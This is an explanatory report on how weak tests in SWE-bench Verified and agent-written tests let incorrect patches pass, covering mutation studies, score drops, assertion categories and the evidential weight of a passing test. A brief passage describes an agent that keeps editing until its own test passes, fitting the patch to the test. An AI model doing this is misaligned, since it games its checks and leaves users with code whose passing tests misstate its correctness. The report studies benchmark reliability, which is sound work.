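PatchDiff needs an agent's patch to compare with the reference patch. Li and colleagues wanted to find weak tests before any agent exploited them, so their tool, STING, makes its own wrong patches.

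STING changes the reference patch in two ways. It applies 32 fixed rules, such as replacing a condition with `False`, and it uses GPT-5-mini to generate ten versions that look plausible but are slightly wrong. The model is given the benchmark's tests and instructions to write code that will probably pass them. STING then discards versions that seem to behave just like the reference, partly by using a language model to check them.

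In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered version passed all the tests. GPT-5-mini produced such versions in 380 tasks, and the fixed rules did so in only 50. The 77% therefore mostly reflects how often a model succeeds when it has read the tests and deliberately tries to get past them, whereas an agent in the benchmark can't read the tests and is trying to write a correct patch.

Some of the survivors may also be harmless. STING tried to write new tests that would catch them, and kept a test only if it met three conditions:

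1. It passes on the reference patch.
2. It fails on at least one surviving version.
3. It still passes when STING rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables.

A language model also screened out tests that seemed tied to the reference patch's implementation, leaving 1,014 tests covering 211 tasks. For the other 174 tasks with a survivor, STING had no usable test to show that the survivor was wrong. On a cautious reading, STING therefore demonstrated a gap in 42% of tasks.

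Li and colleagues ran the new tests on passing patches from the top ten agents on the leaderboard. The tests rejected 329 patches, about 8.5% of the 3,851 passing patches implied by the agents' scores. The agents' scores fell by between 4.2 and 9.0 points. The researchers read 66 of the rejected patches and judged all of them wrong, although the paper elsewhere mentions one ambiguous rejection.

The Django task about `escape()`, django-11276, shows how a real agent's patch got through. The task changes how Django encodes special characters. An apostrophe, for example, used to become `&#39;` and now becomes `&#x27;`. The function `urlize()` has to decode that text before it can turn web addresses into links, so it needs a matching change. The agent Trae changed only `escape()`. In the simplified version that Li and colleagues present, the developer's test amounts to this:

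```python
assert escape("it's") == "it&#x27;s"
```

The assertion specifies the entire output of `escape()`, and Trae's patch produces that output. The error occurs afterward, in `urlize()`. STING's test exposes the missing change by passing text through both functions and checking the final link.

### More tests and more rejections

*SWE-ABS* describes a larger effort to strengthen the same benchmark. GPT-5 first used each task's issue, reference patch and existing tests to write new tests. The researchers told it which patch-related lines its tests had not run, and it added tests for them. GPT-5 then wrote faulty versions of the reference patch that could pass the original tests. Whenever one also passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to catch it.

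The finished tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents. The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. The 30 agents lost an average of 14.6 points.

Nearly a quarter of the rejections come from 53 tasks whose new tests people had to correct because the first version unfairly required details of the reference patch. Leaving those tasks out would reduce rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of passing patches.

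*SWE-ABS* also studied 100 rejected patches. According to its conference slides, 46 used the wrong logic, 29 fixed only part of the problem, 13 confused types such as text and numbers, and 12 mishandled boundary cases such as empty input. In one case of wrong logic, an agent's patch showed Django's "Save as new" button only to users who could both add and change records, when permission to add should have been enough. The benchmark had no test with a user who could add records but not change them.

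Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the same method lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, even though agents' scores were already much lower on that benchmark. In 65% of those tasks, at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, compared with 50% in Verified. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the Pro sample included only tasks that some agent had passed, while the Verified figure includes tasks that no agent had passed and that therefore had no passing patch to reject.

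### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Study and check | Passing patches examined | Failed or flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all developer tests | 877 | 68 failed | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, generated tests | 877 | 260 differed from the reference | 29.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, generated tests | 584, from 26 tasks | 92 failed | 15.8% |
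| Li and colleagues, generated tests | 3,851 | 329 failed | 8.5% |
| *SWE-ABS*, generated tests | 11,041 | 2,184 failed | 19.8% |

Yu and colleagues generated tests with GPT-4o and found 26 tasks in Verified whose original tests were insufficient. Their 15.8% counts wrong patches on those tasks alone, so it isn't a rate for the whole benchmark. *SWE-ABS* ran the UTBoost tests on its own 11,041 patches, and only 105 failed, or about 1%.

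The last two rows are easier to compare because the studies share several agents. These seven had the same original score in both, so the two sets of tests were almost certainly judging the same patches:

| Agent | Original score | With STING's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
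| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |
| TRAE | 75.2% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 67.8% | 60.4% |

The STING paper prints 71.4% for the first agent, but its own count of 32 rejected patches gives 72.4%.

Every agent scored 5.6 to 10.2 points lower on SWE-ABS's tests than on STING's. The patches were the same, so the difference must come from the tests. TRAE ranked last of the seven agents on both sets, but the top-ranked agent differed.

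A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that adding tests can't increase the number of patches accepted from a fixed set. A researcher who generates more tests will therefore tend to report more wrong patches, whether the extra tests find real errors or reject correct code. The drop in score also depends on which model writes the tests. On 50 tasks, *SWE-ABS* reports an average loss of 19.4 points with tests from GPT-5 and 15.9 with tests from GLM-4.7, an open model.

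#### The reference patch as judge

STING and SWE-ABS both require new tests to pass on the reference patch, which doesn't rule out tests that demand its accidental choices.

STING's rewritten versions of the reference patch can expose a test that depends on a variable's name, because renaming the variable makes the test fail. But the rewrites preserve behaviour, so they all pass a test that requires an accidental behaviour. In the pytest task, every such rewrite would still shorten text to 42 characters. Catching such a test takes a judgement about what the issue requires, which STING leaves to a language model. SWE-ABS also had a model loosen such tests, and people still found 53 tasks with unfair ones.

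An older study of Java repairs, described in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, gives some idea of how often disagreement with a reference version means a patch is wrong. Generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. A second review found that ten of the 16 were wrong and the other six were false alarms.

The studies also treat unclear cases differently. Wang and colleagues left two thirds of the differing patches they inspected undecided. *SWE-ABS* counts every rejected patch as incorrect, including the 25 in django-10973 that omitted a conversion the issue never mentioned. Its figure of 19.8% falls within the range of 11% to 31% that is consistent with Wang and colleagues' data, so the two studies may disagree mainly about how to classify unclear patches.

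#### Which agents wrote the patches

The agents that Wang and colleagues studied scored 53% to 62%, while the 30 agents in SWE-ABS scored 70% to 79%. A stronger agent may write fewer wrong patches, but it also passes harder tasks, where there may be more ways for a patch to be wrong.

*SWE-ABS* includes results for 29 model configurations that worked only through shell commands. The weaker models lost fewer percentage points because they had fewer passing patches to lose. GPT-4o's score fell only from 23.2% to 16.8%, but that was 28% of the tasks it had passed. The four best configurations lost 21% to 23% of the tasks they had passed, and the other 25 lost 22% to 34%. The best models did somewhat better, but the gap is small compared with the gap in their original scores.

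The software around the model also seems to matter. GPT-5 lost 25% of its passes in the shell-only set-up and 15% in OpenHands, a more elaborate agent. The two set-ups may have differed in other ways, such as how long the model could reason.

All four studies test whether a patch behaves correctly. A maintainer could reject a working patch because it is hard to read or duplicates existing code. A benchmark that grades patches on whether a maintainer would merge them counts such a patch as a failure. Its scores can't show how many wrong patches passed the tests unless the reviewers record faulty behaviour separately from complaints about code quality.

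### How often the assertion is to blame

The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues. They randomly sampled 77 of the 385 tasks in which an altered patch had passed the tests, and two of the researchers independently classified why the tests had missed it. Wang and colleagues also inspected 77 patches, but the matching number is a coincidence.

| Why the tests missed the altered patch | Tasks | Share |
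|---|---|---|
| They tried too few inputs | 43 | 55.8% |
| They didn't run every path that the patch affects | 15 | 19.5% |
| Their assertions were too weak | 13 | 16.9% |
| They left out relevant conditions in the environment | 6 | 7.8% |

The first, second and fourth causes account for 64 of the 77 tasks. All three concern *x*, the test's input, which includes the calls the test makes and the environment it runs in. In those 64 tasks, a stricter check on what the test already did would usually have made no difference.

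The 13 weak assertions mostly concern which properties of the output a test examines. Li and colleagues use the label for tests that check the visible output but miss its type, structure or attached information, as the paginator test did when it converted each page to a list. Their description of the category doesn't mention tests that read the right value but accept too wide a range, which is a different fault.

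The two researchers agreed closely on the labels, so the main doubt is how far the result generalizes. With only 77 tasks, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 10% to 27% for the share attributed to weak assertions. The altered patches in the sample were also written mostly by a model that had seen the tests, and leaving an untested input broken may be the easiest way to pass a test one has read. An agent that misunderstands an issue could make other kinds of mistakes, and weak assertions might miss a different share of them.

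STING's other measurements also point to missing inputs and paths. In the 211 tasks that received new tests, the original tests ran on average only 41% of the lines in the code around the patch. Among the survivors made by fixed rules, the most common change was replacing a condition with `False`, which a test can detect only if it makes the condition true.

Li and colleagues' sample of 66 rejected patches is closer to what agents really do. They sorted these by what the new tests had added:

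- In 36 cases (54.5%), the new tests used inputs that separate correct code from an approximation. In a scikit-learn task, the original inputs had given the same result whether the code rounded a number or cut off its decimals.
- In 27 cases (40.9%), they followed a result through other functions that depend on it, as in django-11276.
- In three cases (4.6%), they checked an object after its state had changed. One ran a database query before deleting its results, where the original test had deleted them straight away.

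None of the three groups consists of old tests with stricter assertions. Assertions may still have played a part, because a test that follows a result further also needs an assertion about where it ends up. The new tests averaged about five assertions per task, compared with about two in the original tests. Because the new tests both ran more code and checked more of the results, the drop in scores can't be attributed to either change alone.

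The experiment in *SWE-ABS* that added its steps one at a time comes closer to separating them:

| Tests used | Tasks in which a passing patch now failed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| First set of new tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Plus tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Plus tests aimed at surviving faulty versions | 251 | 14.6 points |

Tests that ran more of the relevant lines helped in only eight more tasks. Tests aimed at particular faults helped in another 53, so a test suite can run the relevant code and still miss many wrong patches.

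It would be easy to conclude that weak assertions caused those 53, since the code had already run. But a line can run with an input that hides its fault. One faulty version in *SWE-ABS* comes from Astropy, in a task about reading a file format where "NO" marks a missing value. The program should accept the word in any mixture of capitals and small letters:

```python
if v.upper() == "NO":          # reference patch
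if v == "NO" or v == "no":     # faulty version
```

The tests used only "NO" and "no" as inputs. They ran the faulty line, but no assertion about those two inputs could have rejected it. An ordinary check of the result would catch the fault if a test used "No" as an input. The 53 tasks probably include many like this one, along with some where the assertion was at fault.

These causes are hard to separate even within one project. The *SWE-ABS* preprint uses the django-10973 password test to illustrate tests that run the code but accept a superficially correct result, while the project's later slides use it to illustrate code that the tests never reach. The first description fits better because the test did run the line that stores the password. The test was weak because it used only text passwords.

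Yu and colleagues give a similar example from Seaborn, a plotting library. A function that fits a curve to pairs of values had to handle missing data. The original test left out values from both *x* and *y*. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one that left out a value from *x* alone.

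If weak assertions were responsible for 16.9% of the patches that STING and SWE-ABS rejected, then between 1.4% and 3.3% of all passing patches would be wrong patches that passed because of weak assertions. This rough estimate assumes that agents' mistakes resemble STING's altered patches and that every rejection was fair, and neither is certain. A better estimate would come from keeping each benchmark test's inputs, strengthening only its assertions, and counting how many more wrong patches fail, but none of the four studies did this.

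## What kinds of checks do coding agents write?

Chen and colleagues collected the temporary test files that coding agents wrote in published runs on SWE-bench Verified. The runs used mini-SWE-agent, software that gives the model a command line and one sentence of advice about testing edge cases. The model decides everything else about how to test.

### Assertions in throwaway test files

The researchers searched the logs for commands that wrote a complete Python file with a name like `test_fix.py` or `fix_test.py`. If an agent rewrote a file, they kept only the last version. GPT-5.2 wrote such files in only 12 of its 500 tasks, so they excluded that model. The other five models wrote them in 62% to 99% of their tasks and produced 8,041 files in total.

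A program then parsed each file into a syntax tree, identified Python's `assert` statements and calls to assertion methods such as `assertEqual`, and used fixed rules to sort them into the four forms. It found 8,796 assertions, about one per file.

| Model | Assertions | Sanity | Property | Relational | Exact-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2,159 | 16.4% | 19.9% | 5.3% | 58.4% |
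| Gemini 3 Pro | 466 | 16.7% | 22.5% | 9.2% | 51.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,527 | 14.9% | 22.1% | 3.5% | 59.5% |
| MiniMax M2 | 3,115 | 19.8% | 19.1% | 5.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 1,529 | 18.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 59.7% |
| All five | 8,796 | 17.8% | 19.7% | 5.2% | 57.4% |

Exact-value checks made up more than half of every model's assertions. That probably suits the tasks, because a bug report often gives an input and the output the user expected. Relational checks were the rarest, and that category also includes tests for expected exceptions, so range and tolerance checks must be even rarer.

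Only 161 assertions joined several checks, and the rule for classifying them hardly affects these figures. The exact-value share stayed at about 57% under three other rules. A bigger caveat is that an assertion such as `assert len(rows) == 3` counts as exact even though it checks only the number of rows, so fewer than 57% of the assertions may specify the whole result.

The program also counted statements in files without checking whether they ran. It counted an assertion inside a loop once, however many times it ran, and it counted assertions in functions that nothing calls. It left out scripts with names like `reproduce.py` and checks typed directly into the command line, so GPT-5.2 may have tested its patches more often than its 12 tasks suggest.

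### Printed values

The same files contained 44,196 print statements that displayed a value from the run, about five for every assertion. The count excludes statements that print only fixed text, such as `print("Expected: 3")`. The table gives averages for tasks in which the agent wrote at least one test file.

| Model | Assertions, resolved tasks | Prints, resolved tasks | Assertions, unresolved tasks | Prints, unresolved tasks |
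|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.1 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.9 | 19.0 | 3.6 | 21.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 7.4 | 30.7 | 4.7 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 3.6 | 15.9 | 3.3 | 20.1 |

An agent might check `median` like this:

```python
print("Expected: 2.5")
print("Got:", median([3, 1, 10, 2]))
```

With the original faulty function, the script prints 2.5 and then 3 and finishes without an error. The agent has to read the output, notice that the numbers differ and change the code, so the model is acting as the test oracle.

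An agent that prints a whole user profile may notice that the email address belongs to someone else, which `assert "email" in profile` would miss. But it may also overlook one wrong value among twenty. It also has to read the output again after each edit, whereas an assertion repeats the same comparison every time the script runs.

Between 70% and 78% of each model's prints showed values such as a function's result or an object's field. Another 3% to 7% summarised a length, shape or count. The remaining 19% to 25% reported an error or whether an operation had succeeded, and some of these can make a test weaker:

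```python
try:
    result = median([])
except Exception as exc:
    print(exc)
```

The script catches the exception from `median`, prints it and continues, so it can finish normally even though the function crashed. Without the `try`, the crash would make the script fail, so a script that only called the function would have been a stricter test. The category also includes ordinary status messages, so the 19% to 25% is an upper limit on how often the prints came from code like this.

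Every model printed more on the tasks it failed to resolve, perhaps because harder bugs need more exploration, so the printing may not have caused the failures. Telling models to write new test files, or not to, made no significant difference to how many tasks they resolved.

### Tests that agents submit to projects

Agents also submit tests in pull requests for a project to keep. These tests have a different purpose from a debugging script, so they might contain more assertions.

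In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents made to 2,807 GitHub projects. They defined a patch as all the lines that one pull request added to one test file, and searched 86,156 patches for the text of common assertions.

A patch counted as weak if it had no assertions, or if its only assertions checked that something existed, made a Boolean check without comparing a value, checked that a stand-in function had been called, or compared snapshots. A patch counted as strong if it compared a value or checked for an error, a type or an item in a collection. By this standard, 80.2% of the patches were weak.

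That figure includes changes to existing files, where the assertions may already be in place. For example, a patch that adds an input to an existing list of test cases may need no new assertion. Among new files, which don't have this problem, the share with a strong signal ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex made 65% of the pull requests, so it strongly affects the overall figure. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025 and describe agents that are now well out of date.

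Two of the researchers also labelled 384 patches by hand, and their categories matched those from the automatic search for 86.7% of the patches. Errors in the search are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 80.2%, although both methods covered only the added lines.

Patches from pull requests that fixed bugs had strong signals 25.6% of the time, compared with 18.2% for those that added features. After adjusting for pull request size, project popularity and other differences, Banik and colleagues found that pull requests with at least two kinds of strong check had 28% higher odds of being merged than those with only weak ones. Their unadjusted merge rate was lower, at 59.7% against 72.6%, but they were also larger and belonged to more popular projects. The adjusted result is still an association, and careful developers may produce both better tests and better code.

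Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Beyond Test Presence*. They classified the individual assertions in complete Python test files from pull requests by agents and by people. They labelled 85.4% of the assertions in a random sample of the agents' files as strong, compared with 88.1% in the people's files.

The three-point difference is not good evidence that people write stronger assertions. The tool found assertions it could classify in only 29,353 of 179,732 agent files (16%) and 1,730 of 24,941 human files (7%). It looks for method calls such as `self.assertTrue(...)`, the style of Python's built-in testing library. Tests written for pytest usually use a plain `assert` instead, and Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that missing these invalidates a direct comparison. The tool could be missing a very large share of assertions, since 93% of those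 in Chen and colleagues' files were plain `assert` statements.

The tool also labelled 11.6% of the agents' assertions "unknown", compared with 1.5% of the people's. Jhanglani and colleagues take this as a sign that agents often misspell assertion methods or make them up. But their definition of "unknown" also covers plain `assert` statements and a project's own assertion methods, which are valid.

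The study also compared how often tests used values that tend to expose faults. Zero appeared in 27.7% of the agents' files and 11.2% of the people's, and `None` appeared in 13.4% and 8.3%. Testing a wider range of inputs would be an advantage, because many wrong patches pass benchmark tests that omit the inputs on which they fail. But the tool checks the arguments of every call in a test, so it would count the expected value in `assertEqual(total, 0)` as a zero input.

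Its finding that neither group ever used −1 almost certainly comes from a fault in the tool. Python's parser represents `-1` as a minus sign applied to 1, so a search for the constant −1 never finds it.

### Why 80% weak and 85% strong can both be right

The studies conflict partly because they count different things. Suppose an agent's pull request changes ten test files. In eight of them it only updates an import, and in each of the other two it adds an equality check. Banik and colleagues would label eight of the ten patches, or 80%, weak. Jhanglani and colleagues would count every assertion in the ten complete files. If all of those assertions were equality checks, they would label 100% of them strong, although people could have written some of them years earlier.

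The studies also disagree about which assertions are strong. The table applies each paper's definitions to five assertions:

| Assertion | Chen and colleagues | Banik and colleagues | Jhanglani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| `self.assertTrue(x > 5)` | Relational | Unclear | Strong |
| `assert x > 5` | Relational | Strong | Unknown |
| `self.assertIn(5, x)` | Property | Strong | Weak |
| `self.assertIsInstance(x, int)` | Sanity | Strong | Weak |
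| `self.assertListEqual(x, [5])` | Exact-value | Strong | Strong |

The assertions in the first two rows make the same check. Chen and colleagues classify both as relational because they require an inequality. Banik and colleagues classify a Boolean assertion as weak if it compares no value, and a comparison as strong. The first assertion, `assertTrue(x > 5)`, is hard to place in their scheme because it is a Boolean assertion that compares a value, so its label depends on which text pattern the search matches.

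Jhanglani and colleagues give two versions of their scheme. The simple one goes by the method's name and calls every `assertTrue` weak. The refined one looks inside the brackets and calls this one strong because it contains a comparison. A small rewrite makes it weak again:

```python
ok = x > 5
self.assertTrue(ok)
```

The test accepts the same values of `x`, but the argument is now a plain variable. The refined scheme would also classify `assertTrue(is_valid(x))` as strong, even if `is_valid` returned `True` for every input.

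Banik and colleagues also call snapshot tests weak, although these are an extreme kind of exact-value check. When they counted snapshots and checks on stand-in functions as strong instead, the weak share changed by less than one percentage point.

### Counting individual tests

In a newer study, *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by counting individual test methods. They analysed pull requests merged in 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026, and compared those that showed traces of a coding agent with those that showed none (the human group). People had partly written some of the pull requests in the agent group. Of the test methods added, 6.4% in the agent group and 10.6% in the human group had no explicit check.

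An explicit check is any assertion, a check on calls to a mock object, or an expected exception. Checks inside helper functions don't count. Human tests called helpers slightly more often, so the true difference between the groups may be smaller. The tests without explicit checks were concentrated in a few pull requests.

The 6.4% is much lower than the 80.2% in Banik and colleagues' study partly because the 6.4% counts only tests with no check at all, while the 80.2% includes patches with weak checks. Banik and colleagues also counted any source file in a test folder, which could include helper files with no tests. Milanese and colleagues looked only at merged pull requests, so reviewers may already have asked for missing assertions.

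These differences may not explain the whole gap between the two studies. Only 18% of Codex's new files had a strong signal in the older data, and early versions of Codex may really have written weak tests. But the newer study's unit of analysis is better for judging whether agents' tests check anything, and it found that most agent-written tests in merged Java code do.

Comparisons of how many assertions agents and people write per test can easily be affected by the choice of projects. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) found a median of two assertions in tests written by agents and one in tests written by people, across nine TypeScript projects. It pooled the projects, so the gap could partly reflect which projects used agents most. Milanese and colleagues compared tests of the same length within each project and estimated averages of 2.39 and 2.36 assertions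 for tests that had at least one. The two studies also cover different languages, so they don't directly contradict each other.

Milanese and colleagues also examined what happens when a pull request changes an existing test. The agent group removed all of a test's explicit checks in 0.79% of cases and the human group in 0.49%. A few projects accounted for most of these removals, some of which may have only moved assertions into helper functions. The data therefore don't show that agents weaken existing tests more often than people do.

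### Right values and real faults

Consider how these studies would treat the mistaken test of `median`:

```python
assert median([3, 1, 10, 2]) == 3
```

Its expected value is wrong, but Chen and colleagues would still call it an exact-value check, and Banik and colleagues would call it strong. A Java version would count as having an explicit check in Milanese and colleagues' study. None of these studies measured whether expected values were right, and Banik and colleagues say that finding an equality check doesn't show that it checks the right property.

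None of these studies measured whether the tests would catch a real fault, which depends on the inputs as well as the assertions. Milanese et al. and Yoshimoto et al. both recommend mutation testing as a next step.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while fixing 110 bugs, then ran each check again on the original buggy code. Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare this way, 46.0% also passed on the buggy code, so they gave no evidence that the bug was fixed.

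Xu and Wu illustrate the problem with a function that formats dates incorrectly for some regions. An agent changes the function and writes a test asserting that the output is a string. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the change.

The 46.0% covers both existing project tests that the agent chose to run and scripts it wrote itself, and it combines all forms of assertion. It therefore can't show whether the agent's exact-value checks were more likely to detect the bug than its sanity checks.

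## What does a passing agent-written test show about a patch?

A test that fails on the buggy code and passes on the patch may still be weak evidence that the patch is correct, because many wrong patches might pass it too. How much a pass should raise confidence in a patch depends on how much more often correct patches pass than wrong ones:

weight of a pass = P(pass if correct) / P(pass if wrong).

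Statisticians call this weight a likelihood ratio. After the test passes, the odds that the patch is correct equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

### Working out the numbers

Suppose that 60% of an agent's patches are correct, and that 95% of the correct ones pass a certain test. Out of 1,000 patches, 600 are correct and 570 of those pass. If the test catches only 20% of the 400 wrong patches, another 320 pass, so 570 of the 890 passing patches, or 64%, are correct. The agent learns very little from a pass, because 60% of all its patches were correct to begin with. If the test instead catches 90% of the wrong patches, only 40 of them pass, and 93% of the passing patches are correct.

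| Wrong patches caught | Weight of a pass | Chance of being correct after a pass | Chance of being correct after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 64% | 27% |
| 45% | 1.7 | 72% | 14% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 93% | 8% |

The middle row shows the 90% test when the same agent wrote both the test and the patch and misread the issue the same way both times. If half of the wrong patches share the test's misreading, all of those pass. The test catches 90% of the other half, which is 45% of all wrong patches, and confidence that a passing patch is correct falls from 93% to 72%.

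A second test with the same misreading would barely help. Suppose that, independently of the first test, it also passes 95% of correct patches and catches 90% of the wrong patches that don't share the misreading. Passing both tests then raises the figure only to 73%. Adding more such tests could never raise it above 75%, because the 200 patches that share the misreading would pass them all.

The result also depends on the share of patches that are correct before testing. On harder tasks, where only 20% of patches are correct, a patch that passes the 90% test has a 70% chance of being correct. These calculations also assume that the agent runs the test on a finished patch. If the agent keeps editing until the test passes, it may fit the patch to the test, and wrong patches will then pass more often.

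There is evidence that language models judging answers make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight models. Taking a majority vote can make acceptance less reliable. Suppose each check passes 95% of correct patches, while 60% of wrong patches have a 70% chance of passing each check and the rest always fail. One check accepts 42% of wrong patches, but a majority of three accepts 47%. The majority also accepts more correct patches, 99% instead of 95%, but that increase is proportionally smaller, so a pass is weaker evidence that a patch is correct.

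### How well agents' tests separate right from wrong patches

*SWEPatchTest* measured both rates in the formula. Agents wrote tests for 619 tasks, and the researchers ran each set of tests on an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches from other agents' attempts. The table's last three columns apply the formula to these rates, starting from a 60% chance that a patch is correct and treating every run as either a pass or a failure.

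| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Weight of a pass | Correct after a pass | Correct after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 4.4 | 87% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 4.7 | 88% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 3.0 | 82% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.6% | 80.2% | 2.1 | 76% | 53% |

A pass on these tests is useful evidence, but a failure is often not. A patch that fails Kimi K3's tests is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so an agent that rewrote its patch after every failure would often be changing code that already worked.

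Few sets of tests classified every patch correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol did best. In 9.2% of tasks, its tests failed on the buggy code, passed on the reference patch and classified every patch in the pool correctly. Its tests looked much better without the rest of the pool, since they failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference patch in 59.3% of tasks.

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's weaker tests was for a bug in the web server Caddy, which failed to start when a user gave its `default_bind` setting more than one network address. The test failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch. However, it also required an error when the setting was empty, which the issue didn't ask for, so it rejected a correct patch. Overall, the test accepted 49.1% of the correct patches and rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones, so a correct patch was only about 1.5 times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

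The Caddy test also accepted a patch that the benchmark counts as wrong. The official tests check the order of the addresses, which the generated test doesn't check and the issue doesn't specify. *SWEPatchTest* takes its labels from the official tests, so some of the measured mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. The researchers tried to limit this by removing tasks with poor official tests. They also removed tasks where many agents could easily write a test that reproduced the bug, so agents' tests may do better on ordinary tasks.

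These figures probably overstate how much a pass shows when an agent tests its own patch. The patches came from many different agents, so they were less likely to share a misreading built into a particular test than a patch by the agent that wrote it.

### Does writing tests help agents resolve more tasks?

Chen and colleagues, who classified the assertions in agents' test files, also compared how often six models wrote such files with how many SWE-bench Verified tasks they resolved:

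| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and still resolved more tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly always wrote one. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show what the tests contributed.

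Chen and colleagues therefore changed the prompts to ask GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file per task, and to tell Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any. The third column below gives the share of all tasks in which the agent started or stopped writing test files as requested.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks with the requested change | Resolved before | Resolved after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
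|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 |

None of the changes was statistically significant, but the intervals don't rule out real losses. Kimi K2 Thinking's interval includes a drop of 6.4 percentage points, or 32 of the 500 tasks. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once under each prompt. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, although it resolved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously resolved. Some of the original runs also used an older version of the agent software.

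The savings from not writing tests are clearer than the losses. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking read 49.0% fewer tokens (chunks of text) and DeepSeek read 32.9% fewer. Asking GPT-5.2 to write tests increased its output by 19.8%.

Chen and colleagues didn't count running the project's existing tests or typing a quick check into the command line as writing a test. Agents could still do either, so the experiment didn't compare testing with no testing.

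The results also concern whether writing tests is useful, which is different from how much a pass shows. An agent might get 60 of 100 patches right and write a perfect test for each task. The tests would fail on all 40 wrong patches, but if the agent couldn't fix any of them, it would still resolve 60 tasks, the same number as without tests, even though every patch that passed was correct. A weak test could still raise the total if the values it printed helped the agent find the bug.

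The study didn't measure how much a passing test shows about a patch, which would have required running each agent's final tests on its final patch and comparing the result with the benchmark's grade. The closest figure it reports is the share of test runs that ended with an error code, which averaged 19.8% on resolved tasks and 21.3% on unresolved ones. The difference wasn't significant, but it is only weak evidence about the finished patches, because many runs took place before the fix was complete and a script that only prints values can end normally whatever the values are.

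*SWEPatchTest* gives some reason to think that better test-writing can help with repairs. Adding examples of good test-writing to a small model's training raised its average score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.5% to 71.8%, but the much larger amount of training data could explain part of the gain. With equal amounts of data, choosing examples whose tests separated correct patches from wrong ones gave 70.2%, compared with 69.5% for examples chosen using the reference patch alone.

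### Choosing among several patches

An agent can also write several patches for one issue and use tests to choose which to submit. Iyengar analyses a simple version, in which the agent writes *N* patches, tests each one and submits a randomly chosen patch from those that pass. If none pass, it submits nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a patch is correct, *τ* the chance that a correct patch passes, and *f* the chance that a wrong one does. Any given patch passes with probability *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and

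P(success) = (*τp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

The fraction *τp* / *s* is the chance that a passing patch is correct. The other factor is the chance that at least one patch passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. Writing more patches therefore can't raise the success rate above *τp* / *s*. With the earlier figures of 60% and 95%, the formula gives:

| Patches written | At least one is correct | Success if the test catches 20% of wrong patches | Success if it catches 90% |
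|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 84% | 63% | 79% |
| 5 | 99% | 64% | 93% |

With five patches, at least one is almost always correct, but an agent using the weaker test still fails to submit a correct one 36% of the time. The formula assumes that the patches are independent attempts at one task, but some tasks are so hard that all the attempts are wrong.

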